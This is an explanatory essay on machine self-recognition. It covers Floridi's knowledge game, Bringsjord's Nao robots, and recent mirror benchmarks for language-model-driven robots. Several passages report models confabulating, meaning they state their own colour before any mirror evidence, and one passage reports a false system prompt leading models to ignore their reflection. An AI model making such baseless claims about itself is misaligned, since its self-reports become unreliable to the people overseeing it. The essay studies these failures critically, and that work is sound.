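The evidence that people use inner speech in this way is reasonable but indirect. Chella and colleagues cite correlations between inner speech and measures of self-awareness, and cases in which people lost inner speech after a brain injury and became less self-aware. But psychologists often measure self-awareness by asking people questions about themselves, and an injury that removes inner speech may also make those questions harder to answer.

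Inner speech is a less convincing explanation of mirror self-recognition. According to the research that Chella and colleagues review, children recognise themselves in a mirror at about two, but they talk to themselves aloud most at three or four, and do so mostly silently only by about ten. Chimpanzees pass the mark test without any human language. Inner speech therefore can't be necessary for self-recognition, though it may help people build on it later. Pepper may be a better model of an adult who sees an unexpected reflection and reasons "that must be me" than of a toddler in front of a mirror.

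Chella has described his aims in both modest and ambitious terms. In 2020 he and his colleagues wrote that a robot would also need other abilities, such as comparing itself with others and thinking about the future, to reach "full-blown self-awareness". He later told the Italian news agency ANSA (2021), "We'd like to show that robots are machines able to think." The mirror experiment could support that claim only in a sense of "think" that applies to any program that draws inferences.

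Chella and colleagues wrote that a label reaches Pepper's inner ear just as if someone outside had spoken it. A visitor who said "that robot is me" could therefore put the crucial sentence into the loop, unless another part of the program tracked where it came from. The researchers compared their loop with the textual mirror test for chatbots in *Self-recognition in conversational agents*, which feeds a chatbot's output back to it as input. To pass a test like that, a system has to recognise the words as its own, not just repeat them to itself.

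## The knowledge game played by three Nao robots

The paper that set out Cogito's premises also describes a test in which a robot learns about itself from its own voice instead of a mirror. Bringsjord and colleagues muted two of three Nao robots without telling them, called this a "dumbing pill", and asked all three which pill they had received. The robot that could still speak said it didn't know. It then heard itself, worked out that it could not have taken the dumbing pill, and corrected its answer.

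The test comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argued in 2005 that only a self-conscious player could win it. Bringsjord built robots to win it but doesn't believe they are self-conscious, so he and Floridi can't both be right about what winning shows.

### How people know they are not zombies

Floridi started from a question that the philosopher Fred Dretske had asked two years earlier, which was how people know they are not zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that acts like a person but has no experiences. Dretske assumed that people do know they are not zombies, and wanted to explain how. Someone who looks in the fridge and sees a beer learns something about the fridge, but they can't learn from the beer that they are consciously seeing it, since a zombie would find the same beer in the same place.

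Floridi, in *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game*, agreed that no experience comes marked as conscious, but thought a test could answer the question. A good cook may be unable to name a feeling that proves their skill, but they can cook for judges and point to the result. Similarly, a person who won the right game could cite the win as how they know they are conscious. Losing would prove nothing, because a conscious person could still lose.

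He imagined three kinds of player: humans, robots and zombies. His zombies perceive, talk and reason as well as people do, but they lack phenomenal consciousness and self-consciousness. By self-consciousness he meant awareness of one's own identity, thoughts and experiences. In each version of the game, an experimenter puts the players into states from a list they all know, then asks them which state they are in. Players may use logic and anything they observe, but not introspection or an internal self-test.

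### From fezzes to tablets

The first version is an old logic puzzle, often told about three wise men and their hats. A guard shows three prisoners five fezzes, three red and two blue. He blindfolds the prisoners, puts a red fez on each and hides the other two. Once he removes the blindfolds, each prisoner can see the others' fezzes but not his own. The guard asks A the colour of his fez, and A doesn't know. B, who has heard A's answer, doesn't know his own colour either. C then correctly answers that his is red.

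C can work out that his fez is red from what A and B say. A didn't know his own colour, so he can't have seen two blue fezzes, and at least one of B and C must be wearing red. B heard A's answer, so if he had seen a blue fez on C, he would have known that his own was red. B didn't know, so C's fez must be red. C can reach this conclusion without looking at the others. Three networked computers could follow the same steps, so this version of the game cannot be used to tell people from machines.

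In the second version, the guard gives the prisoners boots that crush their feet, and each prisoner knows at once which kind he has. A robot with a pressure sensor would also know, and nobody could distinguish a zombie's reaction to the boots from a reaction to pain.

The third version uses five glasses, three of water and two of a drink that causes total deafness. When the guard shouts his question, A can answer immediately, because he could not have heard it if he had had the deafening drink. Floridi thought that people and zombies would see this but robots of the time would not, because they did not understand language. He accepted that an engineer could program a robot to answer one such question, but not the open-ended range of questions that work this way.

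In the last version, the guard offers five tablets, three harmless and two that make the taker mute. He asks A which kind A took. A cannot tell and says so. A then realises that his tablet must have been harmless because he has just spoken, and he corrects his answer.

| What the players receive | Where the answer comes from | Who can win, according to Floridi |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue fezzes | The other players' fezzes and answers | Humans, zombies and robots |
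| Ordinary or foot-crushing boots | The boots | Humans, zombies and robots |
| Water or a deafening drink | Hearing the question | Humans and zombies |
| Harmless or muting tablets | The player's own act of answering | Humans |

### An answer that depends on answering

A's "I don't know" helps the others in the fez game because of what it means, but in the tablet game its meaning is irrelevant. A could say "Heaven knows" or hum a tune and still prove that he is not mute. Floridi added that the tablets could instead paralyse the arms, with players answering by raising a hand. The player creates the missing evidence by trying to answer, and then has to notice it.

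Floridi argued that to use that evidence, A must realise that the one who spoke, the one who didn't know and the one who took the tablet are the same agent, and that he is that agent. A zombie could hear a voice and conclude that some prisoner was not mute, without knowing that it was itself that prisoner. Floridi concluded that a winner must be self-conscious. He also held that nobody could be aware of being themselves without knowing what that is like, so self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness and a winner would not be a zombie.

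Floridi admitted that zombies could win if they played as a group. If all three take harmless tablets and answer in turn, C has heard three voices by the end. There are only three players, so nobody is mute, and C can give the right answer without knowing which voice was its own. Floridi therefore counted only the first player's performance, since that player cannot use this shortcut.

The last two versions have almost the same logic. In each, a certain state would have prevented an event, the event happened, and so the player is not in that state. However, a player that has just heard a question cannot be wrong that it was the one who heard it, but it can be wrong about whose voice it heard. The tablet game therefore also requires a player to tell its own sounds from those of others, which is contingency detection applied to hearing.

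### Taps on the head

In *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness*, Bringsjord (2010) argued that AI based on formal logic would be able to win the tablet game in the foreseeable future. Five years later, his group tried the game with robots.

The researchers divided the demonstration into five moments. At t₁, the robots had the rules and access to an automated theorem prover. At t₂, someone tapped sensors on the robots' heads instead of giving them pills. Two of the taps stood for dumbing pills, and the researchers muted the two robots that received them. At t₃, a person asked, "Which pill did you receive?" A language program turned the question into a statement for each robot to prove, namely that it knew it had not taken a dumbing pill.

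None of the robots could prove this, so at t₄ all three tried to say "I don't know", but only one was audible. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, it heard itself, added this fact to its knowledge and tried the proof again. At t₅, it apologised and announced, "I was able to prove that I was not given a dumbing pill!"

Floridi had to exclude the later players in his setup because they could count voices. Here, all three robots answered together, but two were muted, so there was only one voice to count and no robot could use that shortcut.

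### The proof line by line

The proof uses the same logic as Cogito's. K stands for knowing, and the star again marks the first person. D(x, t) means "x takes a dumbing pill at time t", and S(x, t) means "x says 'I don't know' at time t". Bringsjord and colleagues printed the premises and left readers to put the proof together. A slightly shortened version of the proof follows.

| Step | In words | In symbols |
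|---|---|---|
| 1 | I know at t₄ that I myself said "I don't know" at t₄. | K(I, t₄, S(I*, t₄)) |
| 2 | I know at t₄ that t₂ came before t₄. | K(I, t₄, t₂ < t₄) |
| 3 | I know at t₄ that if I took a dumbing pill at t₂, I did not speak at t₄. | K(I, t₄, D(I*, t₂) → ¬S(I*, t₄)) |
| 4 | So I know at t₄ that I did not take a dumbing pill at t₂. | K(I, t₄, ¬D(I*, t₂)) |

In step 3, the robot applies to itself the rule that no robot can speak once it has taken a dumbing pill. This rule is common knowledge, which means that every robot knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Step 4 uses a principle, also supplied by the programmers, that if an agent knows q and knows that p would rule out q, then it knows that p is false. To conclude that it took the placebo, the robot also needs the premise that it took one kind of pill or the other.

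The time index matters because a robot's speech can't show whether it will be given the pill later. If the robot had said "hello" at t₁, it could not use that at t₄ to prove that it wasn't given the pill at t₂. The index also seems to create a contradiction, because the robot says at t₄ that it doesn't know, and then proves that it did know at t₄. Both can be true only if t₄ is a period long enough for the robot to speak, hear itself and draw the conclusion.

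The first-person term creates a larger gap. The question that the prover had to answer was about a robot with the name R3:

K(R3, t₄, ¬D(R3, t₂)).

Step 4 is about "I", and as with Cogito, the logic provides no way to infer a name from "I". The proof therefore needs something to connect "I" to R3, but no printed premise does. The researchers reported that their prover found the proof, so the program presumably made the connection.

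### How the robot knew the voice was its own

The main thing to explain is how the robot came to know that it had spoken, since everything after step 1 is routine. This is clearest in an earlier simulation that Bringsjord and colleagues ran in a two-dimensional game world called PAGI World.

Three simulated robots stood in a room with five pills. The two dumbing pills were red, but only the human operator could see this. The operator dragged a pill onto each robot and then typed the question to R3 in formal logic. The prover failed, and R3 jumped to signal that it had a message, which was "I don't know".

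The program then added the statement in step 1 to R3's knowledge. R3's voice was a line of text on the screen, so R3 did not hear anything. The new knowledge did not restart the prover, so the operator had to type the question again before R3 found its proof.

The researchers wrote that a robot has to start speaking, "somehow 'hear'" that it has spoken, and store what it heard in a form it can reason about. They acknowledged supplying the results of the last two steps in the simulation. They imagined that a real robot would combine the sound with feedback from whatever produced its speech, but they did not aim to model this. They added that the robot's senses would show only that the speaker was R3 or something that sounded very much like R3.

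The researchers wrote that the unmuted robot "is able to hear itself speak", but they did not explain how it identified the voice as its own. It could have matched the sound to its own command to speak, as Nico matched movements to motor activity. But the same method would have misled the two muted robots. All three tried to speak at t₄, so each muted robot would have heard a Nao's voice just when it expected its own.

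A muted robot that made this mistake would have concluded that it had received the placebo and tried to say so, but nobody would have heard it. The researchers did not report what the muted robots concluded. Checking the robots' stored knowledge would have been a simple way to test whether the program could recognise a voice as its own.

A random delay before each answer would also have helped. If each robot waited a randomly chosen whole number of seconds from one to ten, a muted robot would have only a one-in-ten chance of expecting its own voice at the moment the other robot spoke. Comparing loudness might also work, since a robot's own loudspeaker is close to its microphones.

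### A claim that is never heard to be false

In the tablet game, a player that says "I took a harmless one" is always right, because any player that took the other kind can't speak. A Nao could therefore have performed perfectly by playing two recordings, "I don't know" followed by "Sorry, I know now", without hearing or working out anything.

This is a good reason to demand a proof, and the human tester in Bringsjord and colleagues' experiment accepted no answer without one. But the audience heard only the robot's announcement that it had found a proof. The evidence that the robot reasoned is therefore in its program, and the video of the demonstration adds little.

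Floridi did not allow players to test themselves. For a robot, this rule must also cover internal checks, because a robot that could read its own volume setting would know whether it was mute before anyone asked. The Naos seem to have kept to the rule, since all of them failed at first.

### From the disclaimer to the headline

Bringsjord and colleagues called their paper *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, but a disclaimer in an early section explains why Bringsjord denies that his robots are self-conscious. He holds that true self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness and that a mere machine cannot have it, so in his view all robots are zombies. The disclaimer notes that some of his co-authors may disagree. The abstract claims only that the robot has met some of the "structural requirements" for self-consciousness.

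The group wanted those structures because a robot that works among people may have to discuss blame, and to say something like "I am not to blame" it needs some way of representing itself. The paper therefore treats passing Floridi's test as a condition for calling a robot morally competent.

Bringsjord said much the same to Vice, describing the result as progress towards "a logical and a mathematical correlate to self-consciousness". By comparison, he said, the makers of a car that turns and kills someone could not excuse it by saying that it had no real desires if it contained a system that functioned like desires. According to the article, he thought machines may never be truly conscious.

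The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness* said that Bringsjord hoped to show that such machines "can be self-aware", which contradicts his disclaimer. But he had contributed to the confusion by writing, in an e-mail the newspaper quoted, that Floridi's test requires a robot to have "a form of genuine self-understanding". He then listed a proof, a symbol corresponding to "I" and input in natural language, all of which an engineer can supply. A reader who had not seen the disclaimer would probably have taken "genuine" to mean more than that.

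### Simple logic and a memory

The press coverage drew a quick reply from REINS, a Utrecht University project on responsible intelligent systems. Its blog post *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* called the claims "a gross exaggeration", because the robots needed only some well-known patterns of reasoning and a memory of what they had said. REINS argued that observing oneself is probably necessary for self-consciousness but not sufficient, and that remembering one's own words is not a very relevant kind of self-observation. It added that a robot able to observe its own reasoning would have met only a necessary condition.

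REINS is right about the logic, which takes four short steps, but the task needs a little more than memory. All three robots could remember trying to say "I don't know", and for two of them that memory would have supported the wrong answer. The successful robot also had to detect that its attempt had worked. This is still a modest ability, which a program could provide by matching commands to sounds if the robots spoke at different times.

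Floridi's argument works only if a player must be self-conscious to win. He could reply that the Naos did not really win, because the programmers did the recognising for them. That is true of the simulation. But if someone gave a robot a reliable way to tell its own voice from others, it would win as A, in the way Floridi described. The added part would be a sound detector with a label attached. Floridi would then have to say either that this part made the robot self-conscious or that a player can win without being self-conscious.

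The second answer is more plausible. The game requires a player to treat what it learns about the speaker as information about itself, and a program can do this with a symbol. Floridi's definition of self-consciousness requires much more, including awareness of one's own experiences. Perhaps nobody could have that awareness without phenomenal consciousness, but the game doesn't test for it.

Floridi's zombies raise a similar problem. He gave them all of our perceptual and logical abilities, so a zombie could learn that a certain voice starts when it tries to speak and stops when it stops trying, and could use this to win. Floridi ruled this out by stipulating that a zombie doesn't know which agent it is, but then zombies lose the game by definition.

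Bringsjord's own position, that no robot can be self-conscious, leads to the same conclusion. If his robots won, then winning does not require self-consciousness, and his demonstration is better evidence about Floridi's test than about robots.

Gobbo and Benini (2013), in *Why zombies can't write significant source code*, used the game's results to argue that agents without consciousness have no hope of writing significant computer programs. AI systems now write a great deal of professional software. Gobbo and Benini could answer that this software is not "significant" in their sense, but few people would take the software as proof that the systems are conscious. Such arguments are risky because they fail if someone finds a way to do the task without consciousness.

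### Floridi's reply

Floridi answered Bringsjord's argument in *The Philosophy of Information* (2010), five years before the Nao demonstration. He conceded that Bringsjord might be right about what AI would soon be able to do, but doubted that a plan that looked good on paper would work in practice. He wanted a player to pass "regularly and consistently", without help from a favourable setting, and wrote that someone who can read only a text they have already memorised cannot read.

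By that standard, the 2015 demonstration falls short. Bringsjord and colleagues described one successful performance but did not say how many times they had tried. Bringsjord told Vice that the Naos often failed even when the code was correct, sometimes for reasons his group could not explain. The setting was also favourable because the programmers had written the robots' background knowledge for this one puzzle.

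Floridi also quoted Bringsjord's admission that AI of the time could not handle arbitrary questions in ordinary language. Language models have since overcome most of that limitation, so this part of Floridi's caution applies less today.

Floridi's main reply was that he had never meant to challenge AI. A challenge is a claim that something cannot be done, such as "John cannot run a marathon", whereas a test is a conditional, such as "if John can run a marathon, he is fit". He said he had proposed a test so that people who are already conscious could explain how they know it, and that he would not be surprised if Bringsjord turned out to be completely right.

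This answers the charge that he had underestimated engineers, but it does not save the test. If John could finish the marathon by taking a bus, finishing would not show that he was fit. Similarly, if a player without consciousness can win the tablet game, winning cannot be how a person knows that they are not a zombie.

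## Language models given a body and a mirror

Bringsjord's group hand-coded what their Nao robots needed to know about pills and speech. More recently, researchers have connected robots to general-purpose language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. Multimodal models also learn from pictures and can take them as input. Mirrors appear often in the training material of these models. The models can explain that a reflection copies its owner's movements, describe Gallup's chimpanzees and use "I" correctly.

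A language model connected to a robot starts with plenty of information about mirrors but none about the body it controls. It has to get that from camera images, sensor readings or its written instructions. Earlier robots were in almost the opposite position. Nico, for example, had a record of its own motor activity but no information about mirrors.

The results are also harder to interpret, because a model can write "I can see my reflection" whether or not there is one in view, since people have written many sentences like it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes this as the mirror test in reverse, in which people face a system that returns human language to them and may see a mind in it because they supplied the idea of one. Experimenters therefore need to test what a model does when the evidence is missing or when someone has told it something false.

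### A robot asked what it is

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, tested whether a model could work out what kind of thing it was from a robot's sensors. They used no mirror. They connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a Mecabot Pro, a wheeled robot a little over half a metre long that can drive in any direction. Once a second, the model received:

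- the robot's position, orientation and speed;
- its acceleration;
- the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions;
- a colour image from its camera.

The model had to estimate its size, name the kind of entity it was, and describe its movement and surroundings. It also received a summary of its previous answers.

To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers called the sensors "sources of information" and the laser rangefinder "proximity to obstacles" in the prompt they sent with the data. Their sample answer described a blue flying whale, so copying it would be an obvious mistake. They also required an estimate every time and did not allow "unknown".

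These precautions only partly hid the answer. People and animals don't receive their position as coordinates or their surroundings as eight distances, so a model trained on robotics manuals could produce the answer "robot" from the format alone. The researchers' description of the identity field also gives "a robot, a car or a human being" as examples, so the prompt contained the right answer if it included them.

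The model first called itself a "static sensing unit", which scored 0 out of 5 for identity. Its identity score soon settled around 4, and a later answer began "Mobile indoor robot designed for autonomous navigation". A 5 would have required naming the exact product. The average scores were 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings.

The scores were generous. On average, the model estimated the robot's length at 240 mm when it was 541 mm, and its height at 340 mm when it was about 226 mm. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues scored whether the size was plausible for such a robot, not whether it was accurate. They also praised an answer that described "slight positional adjustments to maintain balance", which a robot on four wheels doesn't need to make. Gemini 2.0 Flash both produced and scored the answers, so the scoring may have favored the kind of answer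 the model tends to give.

### What the robot lost without its camera or memory

The researchers then removed one source of information at a time. Without the camera, the average identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often misidentified itself as a hovering drone. Removing the position data, the rangefinder or the accelerometer made little difference. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the remaining sensors compensated for the missing one. The model may instead have mostly guessed what it was from the picture of the room and hardly used the movement data. Removing all the movement data at once would help distinguish between the two explanations.

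Without its earlier answers, the model's scores jumped between 0 and 5, especially for movement. The researchers took this as evidence that self-recognition depends on memory, which connects separate moments. Memory would help a system that receives one snapshot at a time. But the researchers also prompted the model to maintain continuity, so part of its stable "sense of self" may have come from repeating its last answer.

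They also used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that fits a diagram of arrows to the correlations in data. In the diagram they chose, identifying itself helped the model interpret its movement, with almost no effect in the other direction. But a good fit does not show which way an arrow should point, because a model that describes itself as a drone will naturally describe its movement as flight, whichever idea came first.

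A separate navigation program chose the robot's route, so Gemini had no commands of its own to compare with the sensor recordings. Nico, Stoytchev's arm and TIAGo all relied on that comparison. Gemini's answer was about itself because the prompt asked "what are you?" It could have reached the same answer by the same reasoning if the researchers had sent it a recording from another robot and asked what had produced it.

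Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the robot had acquired "coherent self-recognition" and that their work brought machines "one step closer to artificial selfhood". They judged that it had partly reached a developmental level they defined as recognising one's mirror image, although the robot never saw its reflection. The experiment supports the smaller claim that a general model can reasonably guess what kind of machine its data come from. The researchers acknowledged testing only one robot and suggested comparing robots with different bodies, which would be a good test, especially if the data format stayed the same.

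### Finding a colour in a mirror

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid robot in a room with three coloured cubes. The model receives only the robot's view, which does not directly show the robot's own body. The body has a random colour, and the model has to move the robot to the cube that matches it. The model can find out the body's colour by looking in a mirror, which has no frame or label.

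At each step, the model receives one image, its position and a short text about what it has just done. It can move forwards or backwards, turn by 30 degrees, or finish by choosing a cube. It also outputs an estimate of its own colour. An episode ends after 100 steps if the model has not chosen.

This is easier than the mark test in one respect. A blue robot looks blue in a mirror, so the model doesn't need to work out where anything is behind the glass. But it does have to treat the figure in the mirror as itself, which the builders of the Nao had assumed.

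The researchers tested eight models under five conditions, with 21 episodes for each model in each condition, or 840 in all. Four of the models show how much the results varied.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror in the room | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| No mirror | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Mirror, but a false statement about the robot's colour | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
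| Mirror, with one to six other robots | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Partly hidden reflections, with no cube to choose | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | about 0.1 |

Seeing the mirror did not ensure that a model chose the right cube. Gemma4 26B, a smaller model from Google, had the mirror in view at some point in every episode of the first condition but chose the right cube in only 57% of them. Ziliotto and colleagues concluded that weaker models often failed to identify their colour from the reflection and use it. This only partly explains the lowest success rate, 10% for Ministral 3 14B, whose main difficulty was finishing the task. It named its true colour at some point in two-thirds of the episodes, but the published rates imply that it chose a cube in only three and was right in two.

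### Right answers with no mirror

Claude chose correctly 91% of the time with a mirror and 52% of the time without one. Without a mirror, it had no way to see its own colour, so its 11 correct choices there must have come from something other than self-recognition, such as a hidden pattern in the room, a preference for certain colours or guessing. Some of its correct choices with the mirror may have come about in the same way, and without this control an experimenter could not tell how many.

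Guessing is probably enough to explain these results. A model that always picks one of three cubes at random would get at least 11 of 21 right about one time in 18, so such a result is not surprising among eight models. The models as a group also did no better than chance. The published rates imply that the models other than Ministral, which got none right, chose a cube in 95 of the episodes without a mirror and were right in 31 of them, or 33%.

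The low scores of some models in this condition are not failures either. The instructions were to keep exploring if uncertain, so the right response to a room with no mirror was to choose nothing. Gemma4 31B chose a cube in only about four of 21 episodes. GPT-5.1 explored for an average of 98 steps but apparently still chose a cube in every episode. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished after an average of 15 steps, without seeing any evidence of its colour.

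The results without a mirror also help to correct the results with one. Suppose that Claude used the mirror successfully in a share x of episodes and guessed in the rest. Its success rate would then be

x + (1 − x)/3 = 0.905,

which gives x ≈ 0.86. Replacing the one-in-three chance with the 52% that Claude achieved without a mirror gives x = 0.80. On either assumption, the mirror did most of the work, and Claude's result in the first condition is good evidence that it could use a reflection to find out its colour.

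### Colours claimed too early

Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded how often a model claimed a colour before the mirror had come into view, which they called confabulation. In episodes without a mirror, Claude did this in all 21, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 90%, GPT-5.1 in 38%, and Ministral in 24%. The prompt may have encouraged this. Even when there was no mirror, the researchers told the model to identify its colour "using mirror evidence", though they also told it not to invent evidence.

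With a mirror in the room, Claude still claimed a colour too early in 13 of 21 episodes (62%), but this figure is probably too high. In at least 12 of those episodes the mirror came into view later, and Claude's first claim was wrong in only three of them. Guessing among three colours would have produced about eight wrong claims. The room itself probably did not reveal the colour, since the models did no better than chance without a mirror. More likely, Claude glimpsed its reflection before the program recorded the mirror as visible.

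The rates without a mirror don't have this problem, and they are the clearest evidence that a model's statements about itself can have no basis. Claude named its true colour at some point in 76% of those episodes, which it could have done by naming several colours in turn.

### "You are a red robot"

In the third condition, the researchers restored the mirror but changed the first line of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They replaced "You are a robot control agent" with a statement that the model was a robot of the wrong colour. Claude's success rate fell from 91% to 14%, well below chance, although the mirror came into view in every episode.

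Suppose a blue robot is given the prompt "You are a red robot", then comes to a mirror and sees a blue figure. It could conclude that the prompt is wrong, or that the prompt is right and the figure is another robot. A single image fits both conclusions. The robot could decide between them by turning left and right and checking whether the figure turns with it, as a chimpanzee might.

Claude mostly seems to have kept to the prompt. In eight episodes, it named a colour before seeing the mirror. It was wrong each time and later named the right colour in only one. GPT-5.1 was right in 52% of episodes with or without the false statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 95% of episodes but went to the right cube in only a third, so a model could describe itself correctly without acting on the description.

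Ziliotto and colleagues treated this condition as a test of whether a model trusts visual evidence over a false belief. That is a little unfair to Claude, because companies generally train models to trust the system prompt, and a person might also believe a reliable source over a doubtful reflection. But the model had instructions to use mirror evidence. Most of the earlier robots could not have been misled this way, because they could not be told what they looked like.

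### Other robots in the room

The researchers added other moving robots in the fourth condition so the model would have to find the reflection that moved when it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 71% of episodes, and Claude and Qwen in 67%. In nine episodes, Claude named the wrong colour before the mirror came into view, perhaps because it had mistaken another robot for itself. It later named the right colour in all nine.

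These successes don't show that the models compared movements. Some of the other robots could be the same colour as the model's own, and mistaking one of those for a reflection would still lead to the right cube. The model also saw only one image at a time, so it had to rely on its written notes about earlier images to compare its movement with the figure's. Like Pepper's inner speech, these notes would lose most of the detail of a movement.

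All the models did badly or only moderately well in the fifth condition, where clutter and other robots sometimes blocked the reflection. Ziliotto and colleagues attributed this to the partly hidden reflections, but the task had also changed. The prompt, as printed, asked the model only to explore the room and observe the other robots, and required it to fill in a field called "identification", without ever asking for the robot's own colour. Many models left the answer as unknown, which may mean that they could not interpret the reflection or that they did not infer from the prompt that they should report the colour.

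The researchers described the task as a test of a practical ability, not of self-awareness in a philosophical sense, and acknowledged that the models may recognise mirrors from their training even without a frame or label. They thought the evidence was strongest when a model looked in the mirror, then named its own colour correctly and went to the right cube. Claude usually did all of this under the first condition.

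### A hand and a mark

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to Gallup's test. In the simulation, a body with a mark on it stands in front of a mirror, and a fixed camera supplies the images. The model moves a hand one step at a time in any of six directions, and succeeds if the hand comes close enough to the mark on the body itself. It can take up to ten more steps than the shortest route requires.

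The scenes are the same at all four levels, but the instructions give fewer hints at each successive level. At level 0, they mention the mirror and include a template for reasoning about it step by step. Level 1 removes the template, and level 2 also removes any mention of the mirror. At level 3, the instructions also omit that the mark is on the model's own body.

Across all four levels, human players succeeded every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 17.0% of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.5% and GPT-4.1 in 11.5%. A program that moved the hand at random succeeded in 1.5%, and most of the 18 models did no better. These averages don't show the sharp drop between levels 1 and 2.

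| Level | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude's steps that brought the hand closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: told about the mirror, with a reasoning template | 50.0% | 43.9% | 18.8% | 67% |
| 1: told about the mirror | 9.1% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 62% |
| 2: not told about the mirror | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 3: not told about the mirror or whose body has the mark | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |

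No model succeeded at level 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at level 3. Its 3.0% success rate is consistent with two successes in 66 attempts, too few to distinguish from luck.

### Worse than random

Random movement brought the hand closer to the real mark on about 49% of steps. When Claude had no hint about the mirror, it did so on only 27% (last column of the table), so it moved away from the mark more consistently than chance would. Guo and colleagues call this "mirror-self confusion", in which the model steers the hand towards the body in the mirror instead of the real one.

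Suppose that the hand starts 40 cm in front of the mark, on the side nearer the mirror, and that it has to come within 10 cm. The reflected mark appears behind the glass. Three 10 cm steps towards the reflection leave the hand 70 cm from the real mark. Guo and colleagues measure progress by

1 − (final distance − threshold) / (starting distance − threshold),

which is 1 for a hand that just reaches the threshold and 0 for one that ends as far away as it started. Here it is 1 − 60/30 = −1. Claude's average at level 2 was −1.07, which means that the distance it still had to cover had roughly doubled.

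A sentence about the mirror was therefore enough to change the direction in which Claude usually moved the hand. Claude didn't work out from the pictures that there was a mirror, but once told, it could apply what it had learned about mirrors. Hart had also supplied Nico with this fact, in its program, before the robot saw anything.

Guo and colleagues concluded that current models lack robust "self-referential understanding". The failures at level 2 are weak evidence for this, because the instructions still told the model that the mark was on its own body, but not that part of the picture was a reflection. A model could also pass levels 0 and 1 by treating the body as an object seen in a mirror, without recognizing it as its own. Only level 3 tests that recognition, and a model that doesn't detect the mirror will fail there for the same reason as at level 2.

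Steering was also a problem, and even with every hint, the best model succeeded only half the time. GPT-4.1 did better without the reasoning template than with it, so the levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty. The task also gave the model its goal, and no model had to notice that the mark was unusual, whereas the Nao had to learn to do this from images of its unmarked face.

Most models did worse with robot bodies and hands than with human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 21.9% of attempts with human bodies and 4.2% with robot bodies. Guo and colleagues suggested that this was because the models had learned mainly from images and descriptions of people. This is plausible, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with the robots. If the explanation is right, what a language model has learned about "my body" is mostly about human bodies.

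### Models that cannot feel their limbs

Neither benchmark gave the models a sense of their own joints, and other experiments suggest that this is an important omission. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine multimodal models controlling a simulated human-like body. The legs and feet bumped into things on 28% to 45% of steps, and the head on fewer than 7%. In one case, an arm knocked over a chair that had been in plain view a few frames earlier, and the model never detected the contact.

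The paper attributes 81% of failures at handling objects to poor body awareness. It also acknowledges that the set-up is partly responsible, since the models received images and text but no joint signals or sense of touch, without which a person would also bump into things.

Giving a model its robot's joint angles does not by itself solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested whether a program could pick out its robot's outline from two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, given the angles, chose correctly 63% of the time when the other outline was a person's and 59% when it was an identical robot's. LLaVA, an older open model, scored 77% beside a person but only 49% beside an identical robot, so it was probably choosing whichever outline looked more like a robot.

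The program that Chen and colleagues built for the task did far better, but it had learned from thousands of frames of the robot moving, and the general models had not. A fairer comparison would first let the general models move the robot for a few minutes and watch what happened, as Nico did.

### Newer models

The models in both benchmarks are now out of date. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), a comparison of language models as robot controllers, cites GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. No one appears to have published a rerun of either benchmark with these models, so the existing scores may considerably underestimate what current models can do.

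Liu and colleagues provide the closest recent evidence, although they tested how well robots handled objects near mirrors, not whether the robots recognised themselves. The system based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 65% of attempts without a mirror, 62.5% with one upright mirror and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. When a T-shaped block touched its own reflection and the two looked like one object, the system pushed the real block clear in all 15 attempts, often by adjusting after it bumped into the glass.

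Liu and colleagues also hid some blocks and cups from the main camera so that it could see them only in a mirror. Astra's robot touched the real cups in every attempt, whether or not the instructions mentioned the mirror. In MirrorBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had usually moved the hand the wrong way without a hint about the mirror. But cameras on the wrists of Astra's robot could see some of the hidden objects directly, so Astra may have found the cups without the mirror. The robot completed the task in one of five attempts with the original instructions, none of five with a brief hint, and one of five with a detailed description.

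## Robots measured against infants

Human infants get to know their own bodies long before they understand mirrors, whereas for a robot run by a language model the order is reversed. By about five months, infants can tell live video of their own kicking legs from a recording, but most don't touch a mark on their own face when they see it in a mirror until they are about a year and a half old. A roboticist who compares a machine with an infant therefore needs to specify which ability is being compared.

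### Live legs and recorded legs

Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, sat infants in front of two television screens for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of legs. Earlier experimenters had used faces, but a live image of one's own face keeps eye contact, as a mirror does, and a recorded face does not. Using legs removed this difference. All the infants wore yellow booties, and the camera's angle made their feet point up the screen, as they do when an infant looks down at them.

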